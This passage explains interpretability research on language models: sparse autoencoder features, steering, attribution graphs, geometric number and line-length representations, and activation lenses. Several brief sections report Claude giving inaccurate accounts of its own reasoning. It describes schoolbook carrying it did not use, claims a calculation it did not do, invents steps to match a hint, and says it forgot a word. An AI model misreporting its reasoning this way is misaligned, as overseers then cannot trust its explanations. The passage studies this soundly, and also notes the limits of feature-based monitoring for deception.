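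A label based on the strongest examples can therefore mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes *Scaling Monosemanticity* for this, pointing out that most text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Another researcher, commenting on the same post, agreed that labels shouldn't rest on the strongest activations alone, but argued that strength should count because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Both are right about the facts. The label describes strong activations well, but it is a poor guide to the weak ones, which are more common.

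Testing rival labels for a feature helps more in identifying what it represents than collecting more examples of the same kind. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature could have represented Python, typos or the word "right". Templeton and colleagues found that it was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code.

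Features were also much easier to understand than neurons. Claude 3 Opus used descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons to predict their activations, and it was much more accurate for the features. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### What steering proves

Labels describe when a feature is active. To find out what it does, researchers steer the model, which means that they set the feature to a chosen strength and let the remaining layers run. If the feature's old strength is f and the new one is f′, they change the activation to

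**h**′ = **h** + (f′ − f) **d**

This leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing **h** with an edited reconstruction would also delete that part, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that researchers could then no longer tell the effect of the feature from the effect of the deletion.

When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Increasing the code error feature made Claude invent an error message for a correct program. Setting the same feature far below zero on a faulty program made Claude predict the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they increased a feature for addition, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and explained that the function returned the sum.

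The last two results are more convincing. Almost any theory about the bridge feature predicts more talk of bridges, whereas the answer 3 is a specific wrong answer that follows only if the model treats the function as addition. Still, setting a feature to several times its normal maximum, or far below zero, produces activations that the model never generates by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using values that occur naturally, comparing the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions, and checking what else changes.

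An intervention can have a precise effect through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, and a simple version needs only two numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0 in normal use, but a positive value would make the model answer "true". A researcher suspects that the direction (0.71, 0.71) represents truth. Its dot product is 0.71 with the true statement's activation (1, 0) and −0.71 with the false one's (−1, 0), so it separates the two cases. The researcher then adds enough of the direction to (−1, 0) to raise the dot product to 0.71. The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "true". The direction works as a probe and as an intervention, even though the model's normal answers don't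 depend on it.

Steering is also less reliable than the bridge example suggests. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a feature's direction can differ between layers or languages, increasing the size of a change may stop increasing its effect, and directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so changing one feature usually changes others slightly.

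### Features that split, and features that go silent

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet differed in how much they covered and in how finely they divided the same material. In an example of what researchers call feature splitting, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

The training objective can produce splits that don't reflect the model, so the eleven features were not necessarily there all along, lumped together by the small dictionary. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "San Francisco" and "restaurant", and a text contains both at strength 1. An SAE with an entry for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single entry for "restaurant in San Francisco", which points halfway between the two, reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of only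 √2, about 1.41. If such texts are common and the dictionary has space, training favours the combined entry, even though the model only added two separate concepts.

These cases are hard to tell apart by looking at the dictionary, so we can't estimate how many concepts a model has by counting the entries. Some newer SAEs learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, which at least keeps the general features when the specific ones appear.

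In a related problem called absorption, a general feature can stay inactive on an input it should apply to because a more specific feature already includes its pattern. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes the pattern for the initial L, leaving the general feature at zero on "lion" lowers the sparsity penalty. Someone monitoring the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter. For the same reason, an inactive "deception" feature would be weak evidence that a model isn't representing deception.

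### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction that points to Monday, the reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The reading along this single direction shows how far a day is from Monday, but not whether it comes before or after. Moving one day ahead is a rotation rather than the addition of a fixed vector, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction than the one from Thursday to Friday.

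The strength of this counterexample depends on how linearity is defined. With seven directions, one for each day, the right day always has the highest reading, so a linear probe would pass the test that Lee and colleagues propose. Elhage and colleagues had also anticipated that one can describe nonlinear representations as linear ones with more exotic features, in this case the two coordinates of the plane. The example does contradict the stronger idea that each concept is an independent component present in some amount.

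An SAE could cover the circle with seven entries, and a researcher could label every one correctly, but the labels would not show that the days of the week form a cycle. A model would need that structure to work out which day comes three days after Friday. Other methods now look for planes or curved surfaces in activations instead of single directions.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

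A more basic worry is that the method itself might produce some features. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several of the settings Heap and colleagues tested, the features got average interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

An SAE trained on a random network can still find features that are easy to describe, because the network gives each word its own vector and its input is ordinary text. The SAE could easily find a direction that is active on the word "bridge", for example, and a labelling program would give it a good score. This result discredits the average scores as evidence that SAEs have found something the model learned, but it casts much less doubt on individual features with better support. An untrained network has no way to connect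 a misspelled variable in Scheme with division by zero in Python, and nobody could make it write a plausible error message by strengthening one direction.

Šekrst and Geld identify a similar weakness in the usual test for labels, which checks whether a label predicts when the feature will be active on new text. A label can pass because it describes something that tends to appear alongside what the feature represents, and then fail on text where only one of the two appears.

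### Simpler methods on practical tasks

If SAEs find the concepts a model works with, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected such requests better than probes built on SAE features, particularly on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

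Other comparisons point the same way, with some complications. One early study found that SAE features were better for classifying texts than the model's activation at the last token. But when other researchers let ordinary probes combine information from all tokens, most of the apparent SAE advantages in their own tests shrank. In a test that steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a score of 42.3 for SAE features and 84.5 for a much simpler method, which uses the average activation on texts in that language minus the average on other texts as the direction. The two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. Attempts to make models refuse more often by permanently turning up a refusal feature have also harmed unrelated abilities.

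Defenders answer that these tasks are unfair to SAEs because someone has already decided what to look for and labelled examples of it, which makes training a probe the obvious method. An SAE is supposed to find things nobody has thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude to forget a word. It said it had, although a transformer cannot delete a word from its input. Among the features active just before this answer, they noticed one for inner conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. When they set that feature to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't really forget it.

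They also compared features with directions computed from the same few positive and negative examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This is evidence for using SAEs when examples are scarce, and it is consistent with the later results, in which the simpler methods had plenty of labelled data.

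By October 2026, the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues recommended different methods for different tasks. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe to detect something known in advance, and with directions taken straight from the activations to control a model's output. They find an SAE more worthwhile when researchers want to explore or have many questions about the same model, because researchers can train the dictionary once and reuse it. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on one prompt, rely on related dictionaries. Researchers can no longer claim that SAEs are the best tool for most jobs, but they still describe activations as sums of a few directions. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from that description.

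### How much the dictionary leaves out

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their largest dictionary had a feature for each London borough. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name streets in many of them, but only about 60% had a feature. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often didn't. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

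A concept without its own entry in the dictionary may still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other features. Features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, just as people combine words to describe something they have no name for. A missing entry therefore matters less if the dictionary has other features that together identify the concept.

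The part of the activation that no combination of entries reproduces is a more serious problem. When a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, this part is the remaining 35%. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of this error vector and over 90% of its length. It also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. A good part of the error is therefore not random noise but structure that existing dictionaries miss, and adding entries may not be enough to capture it. Explaining 65% of the variance also doesn't mean that people can read 65% of Claude's activations. Variance explained measures how much of the vector's variation a reconstruction captures, and a small component can still determine the next token. The 65% also includes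 features that are unlabelled or wrongly labelled.

Features resemble a vocabulary in that people can look them up, understand many of those they look up, and test them by changing the model's behaviour. Nobody could learn 12 million of them, but a program can list the few hundred that are active at a token. Unlike English words, which speakers share, the features in an SAE depend on the dictionary size and penalty that researchers chose, and different choices would divide the same activations into different features. Models also represent some things that people would rarely put into words, such as the number of characters in the current line. For many concepts, people can now find out whether a model is representing them, but no large model has a complete dictionary with one correct entry for each thing it represents.

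## How the model calculates with these directions

Suppose the features "Mars" and "red" are both active while a model processes "The colour of the fourth planet is". "Mars" may have led to "red", or the model may have got to "red" directly from the words "fourth planet", with "Mars" playing no part in the answer. A list of active features doesn't show which happened, because it leaves out how they influence each other. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present a method that tries to identify these influences. It produces a diagram of them for one prompt, called an attribution graph.

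### Building an attribution graph

The MLP steps make tracing hard because their neurons rarely have a single meaning. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. To make this prediction, the transcoder uses a few active features from a large dictionary, and people can try to label those features.

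Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the third layer, for example, the transcoder computes

**a**₃ = JumpReLU(**E**₃**x**₃)

**ŷ**₃ = **D**₁₃**a**₁ + **D**₂₃**a**₂ + **D**₃₃**a**₃

Here **x**₃ is the residual vector at that layer, and the matrix **E**₃ turns it into one number per feature. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero, which gives the feature strengths **a**₃. The matrix **D**₁₃ contains the vectors that first-layer features write to the third layer, and **ŷ**₃ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

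The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, averages 235 active features per token, and has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was wrong or very confident.

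A substitute that matches the original model's output half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as fixed vectors, and they freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual vectors at their values in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.

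In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature is active at strength 2 and has a weight of 0.6 on a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 1.2. A "state" feature contributes 0.3 and an error vector 0.1. Dallas has then supplied 75% of the total of 1.6. If "Texas" in turn supplies half the input of a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. To find the total influence of every feature on every other, a program adds up the paths of all lengths,

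**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + …

where **A** contains the shares for single steps, computed without regard to sign. It then deletes the features with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of them, while the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

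Everything so far describes the corrected copy. In the last step, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features, and especially the answer, change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

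The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital together activated features that promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital features instead, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

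They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". It had combined the new state with the request for a capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce this answer, and if the California features only made the model talk about California, it could equally have answered "Los Angeles". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger injection, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

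The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this shortcut exists alongside two-step reasoning, so the model seems to have answered this prompt partly from memory.

### A rhyme before the line begins

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead. They expected it to write rhyming lines word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They were surprised to find that it had planned the rhyme before writing the line.

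Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed that part of the line too. When the researchers injected a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

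The researchers repeated the injection on 25 randomly chosen poems, using "rabbit" and "green", and report that the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. One of their sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the spelling.

In the carrot poem, injecting the feature affected the last word only when it was added at the line break. This counts against the simpler explanation that an injected feature makes its word more likely wherever it is added. The result fits a mechanism in which the model stores candidate words at the line break and its attention heads read them from there while it writes the line.

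Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, and the graphs can't show which.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing intermediate steps. Its attribution graph shows several parallel paths. One uses rough sizes, leading from a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another uses last digits, leading from a 6 and a 9 to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

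The last-digit path depends on features that resemble entries in an addition table. One of them is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't skip this step and recognise the sum directly. A feature adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, because both make 5. If *t* stands for the total before the threshold, then

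t(1, 4) + t(2, 3) = t(1, 3) + t(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well, so the feature would wrongly be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for one particular pair of digits avoids the problem, and a later feature for "ends in 5" can collect all the pairs that lead to 5.

Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have suggested 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading numerical rules into such results.

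A better test of the label came from text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, so the model had to add 36 to 59 here too. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the label implies.

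Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn at school. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation as well and found the same features as before. The model's account is correct that 6 + 9 determines the last digit, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the sum instead of a carried 1. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic in a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

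So asking a model what its numbers mean is not a reliable way to read them. In another example from Anthropic, Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. This alone is weak evidence, since their tools miss much of what the model computes. But when they gave Claude a hint about the answer, they found that it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

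### Addition as rotation

An addition table records that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but it doesn't use the order of numbers. Other researchers describe a more compact method, in which a model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation.

Suppose numbers are placed around a circle, with 36 degrees for each unit. Ten units make a full turn, so 6, 16 and 36 are all at 216 degrees, and 9 and 59 are both at 324 degrees. Adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 is 5 × 36, the last digit of 36 + 59 is 5.

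An activation can represent an angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.81 and −0.59 for 216 degrees, and 0.81 and −0.59 for 324 degrees. The standard formulas for the sum of two angles then give

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = −0.65 − 0.35 = −1

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees. These formulas multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, so a network needs nonlinear steps to compute or approximate them.

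85 and 95 are at the same point on the circle because both end in 5. A second circle, with 3.6 degrees per unit, separates them because a full turn takes 100 units. On each circle, the model can then score each candidate by the dot product of its position with the computed position, and add the two scores.

| Candidate | Score on the 10-unit circle | Score on the 100-unit circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
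| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

On the 100-unit circle alone, 95 scores only slightly higher than 94. It is clearly ahead only when the scores from all the circles are added, much as Claude's graph reaches 95 by combining a rough estimate with the last digit.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a model trained from scratch on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again after a fixed value, as on a clock, where six hours after 9 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The model had learned to place its inputs on a circle and combine the two rotations. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that general-purpose language models represent numbers on a helix, which adds to the circle a direction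 along which numbers grow steadily. On a helix that turns once every 10 numbers, 5 and 15 have the same angle but different heights. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found components for a number's size and for its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those components preserved much of the models' performance on addition.

Štefánik and colleagues looked for these wave patterns in ordinary text that uses numbers in contexts such as medicine and cooking. Their probe scores every whole number from 0 to 999 using sine waves whose lengths it learns from examples. Across the layers of six models, its accuracy was above 90% in most cases. In the one model for which they report the full comparison, a probe fitted to one layer also worked well on most others, apart from the first and last. Such a stable code would let later layers calculate with a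 number in the form that earlier layers stored it. The researchers also found that strengthening the wave pattern can reduce arithmetic errors, which suggests that models use it.

The rotation account and the addition table may describe the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially precise and imprecise versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A feature for one pair of digits would then cover one spot in a continuous arrangement. But the match is incomplete, because some important features in Claude respond to sums that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these well. Ameisen and colleagues leave open which description is more basic.

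### Counting characters along a curve

The case for geometry is stronger in line breaking, a task that people do by eye. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only token IDs, not an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

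In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". Eight characters remain, but the word and the space before it take up nine, so the model starts a new line. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not written yet.

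Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's average activations for the 150 possible character counts form a twisted curve, and that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layer predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the model does not store the count along a single direction. Ten features each cover part of the curve, with some overlap. One, for example, is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curve is a compromise between a single straight direction, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would take up too much space.

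Some attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other. In a simplified version, both curves are the same flat circle, with 2 degrees per character, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. A head that rotates the count by another 16 degrees produces the largest possible dot product, 1, when exactly eight characters remain. For a count of 20, the positions are still 44 degrees apart after the rotation, and the dot product falls to 0.72. Several heads with different rotations together give a more precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

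To test the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took the prompt with 42 characters, subtracted the average pattern for the true count and added the pattern for another count. Making this change in only the curve's six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. Deleting those dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, so the deletion did not simply damage the model in general.

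This is one of the clearest explanations of a computation inside a commercial model, but it contains few everyday concepts. People can label a feature "35 to 55 characters into the line", but ten such labels don't explain how the model compares a count with a width, whereas the rotation does. People can understand this part of the model through mathematics, without translating each vector into a phrase. The features still helped Gurnee and colleagues find this computation. They had first tried probes and interventions without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

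Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in freely downloadable models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

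Many failures come from freezing attention. The graph shows what information an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier mention, but not how the head found the word that followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

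In other cases the transcoder's errors hide the computation. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but the graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely error, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. A graph also shows only active features by default, though a feature that another has suppressed can matter just as much. For example, Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names suppress that default. Explaining why it answered a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires noticing that the features for declining are inactive.

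Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. An attribution graph explains the transcoder, and it explains Claude only if the transcoder works in the same way. Matching outputs can't establish this, because two different mechanisms can give the same results on every test. They reply that the interventions change Claude itself, which answered "Sacramento", and that predictions from a badly wrong graph would tend to fail. They add that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder.

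The interventions also test the graphs rather coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the model and in its corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

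The transcoder may also make chains look shorter than they are. Suppose a model writes a pattern for Texas in one layer and, because of it, a pattern for Austin several layers later. The transcoder could use a feature for each step, or a single Dallas feature that writes both patterns. Training penalises active features, so it favours the single feature, which gives the same outputs with fewer of them. The graph would then show a direct link where the model took two steps. This bias probably did not create the route through Texas that Lindsey and colleagues found, but it could explain part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

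Researchers outside Anthropic can now check such results on other models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for popular open models. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) reports that by August the library's public web interface also supported interventions, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations had published a joint overview of the method.

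In 2026, Anthropic also used attribution graphs to check a faster method that translates activations into English. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which researchers rigged a tool to return a different result from the one Claude had already worked out. Claude ignored the tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. The English translation of its activations mentioned a stored answer, and an attribution graph confirmed that Claude was using one. Studying a graph can take hours, which is easier to justify when the faster method has already produced a specific claim to test.

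## Reading activations as lists of words

The simplest way to turn an activation from the middle of the stack into words is to apply the model's output step to it early. This method is the logit lens:

LogitLens(**h**) = softmax(**W** norm(**h**))

Here **h** is the residual vector at any layer and position, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and **W** is the unembedding matrix. Sorting the results gives a ranked list of tokens. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labelled examples, and unlike an SAE, it doesn't require anyone to name its directions afterwards, because each one already belongs to a token.

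The list shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. This is almost true near the final layer. In earlier layers, the model hasn't yet computed much of what it needs, and later layers also change which directions represent which concepts. An early vector may contain "spider" along a direction that barely resembles the row for "spider" in the unembedding matrix. The explainer *J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It covers layers 15 to 30. In the earliest of these, the top tokens are vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

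The tuned lens tries to fix this with a correction for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens(**h**) = softmax(**W** norm(**A**ℓ**h** + **b**ℓ))

Training sets the matrix **A**ℓ and the vector **b**ℓ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) compares both methods with a new one, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

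One test prompt had the answer "red", with Mars as an unstated intermediate step. As depth increased, the J-lens's top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, and it did so better than the other two lenses at every depth. The J-lens was the worst of the three through most of the network. But seeing "red" early doesn't help explain how the model reached that answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens hardly used the activation, and its advantage over the logit lens came from **b**ℓ, which is the same for every input.

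### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens is based on effects rather than predictions. It estimates which tokens a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation changed slightly.

For one prompt, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix describes these effects. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number of the final residual vector changes with the *j*-th number of the intermediate one. If the entry is 3, raising the intermediate number by 0.01 raises the final one by about 0.03. Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices for many prompts and average them:

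**J**ℓ = E[∂**h**final,t′ / ∂**h**ℓ,t]

The average runs over prompts, over positions *t* where the change happens, and over positions *t′* at or after *t* where it has an effect. The standard version uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

JLens(**h**) = softmax(**W** norm(**J**ℓ**h**))

The J-lens is the logit lens with one additional matrix, which stands in for the layers that the logit lens skips. Each token's row in the product **WJ**ℓ is its J-lens direction, and the J-lens ranks tokens by the dot product of their directions with the activation.

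Averaging over contexts separates the concept from its use in a particular prompt. The numbers in this invented example show how much the same small addition to an activation raises the scores of four words in different texts.

| Text | "red" | "war" | "Phobos" | "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the colour of a planet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An essay on Roman gods | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A list of moons | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
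| A news report about a rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The label for this addition would be "red" if it were based on the colour question alone. Over all four texts the label is "Mars", because Mars could come up in any of them, while the more specific effects usually differ from text to text.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens did best on all six. It was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions and on associations, but much better on the other four sets, which included multilingual prompts and poetry. A J-lens averaged over only ten passages still beat both older methods. On the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and was the top token in layers 22 to 24, several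 layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

In Claude, the lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, they often contained concepts that were in neither the input nor the output, and in the last few layers they showed the next token instead. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 came last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

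### The J-space and its 25 directions

A vocabulary has more tokens than a residual vector has numbers, so adding and subtracting enough J-lens directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time. They define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding at most *k* J-lens directions in positive amounts. For a real activation, an algorithm looks for the closest such sum,

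**h** ≈ a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + … + aₖ**v**ₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

and this sum is the activation's J-space part. The J-space is not a separate group of neurons, and both parts of the activation use the same numbers.

The researchers usually set *k* to 25 or less. They chose this limit by adding directions until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of directions was about 25.

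Anthropic summarizes this as "a few dozen concepts", but several directions can belong to one concept. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the list also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude read long lists of unrelated words, the researchers found only about six of the words read so far at any comma when they pooled the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When Claude read 80 words from the same category, they found nearly all 80 after it had read only the first few. They conclude that Claude was using the words to represent the category rather than remembering 80 separate items.

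### Replacing one word with another

A word at the top of the list may have no part in the computation that leads to the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two J-lens directions. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited one contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix **V**, the edit is

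**c** = **V**⁺**h**

**h**′ = **h** + **V**(swap(**c**) − **c**)

where **V**⁺, the pseudoinverse of **V**, measures the two amounts while allowing for any overlap between the directions.

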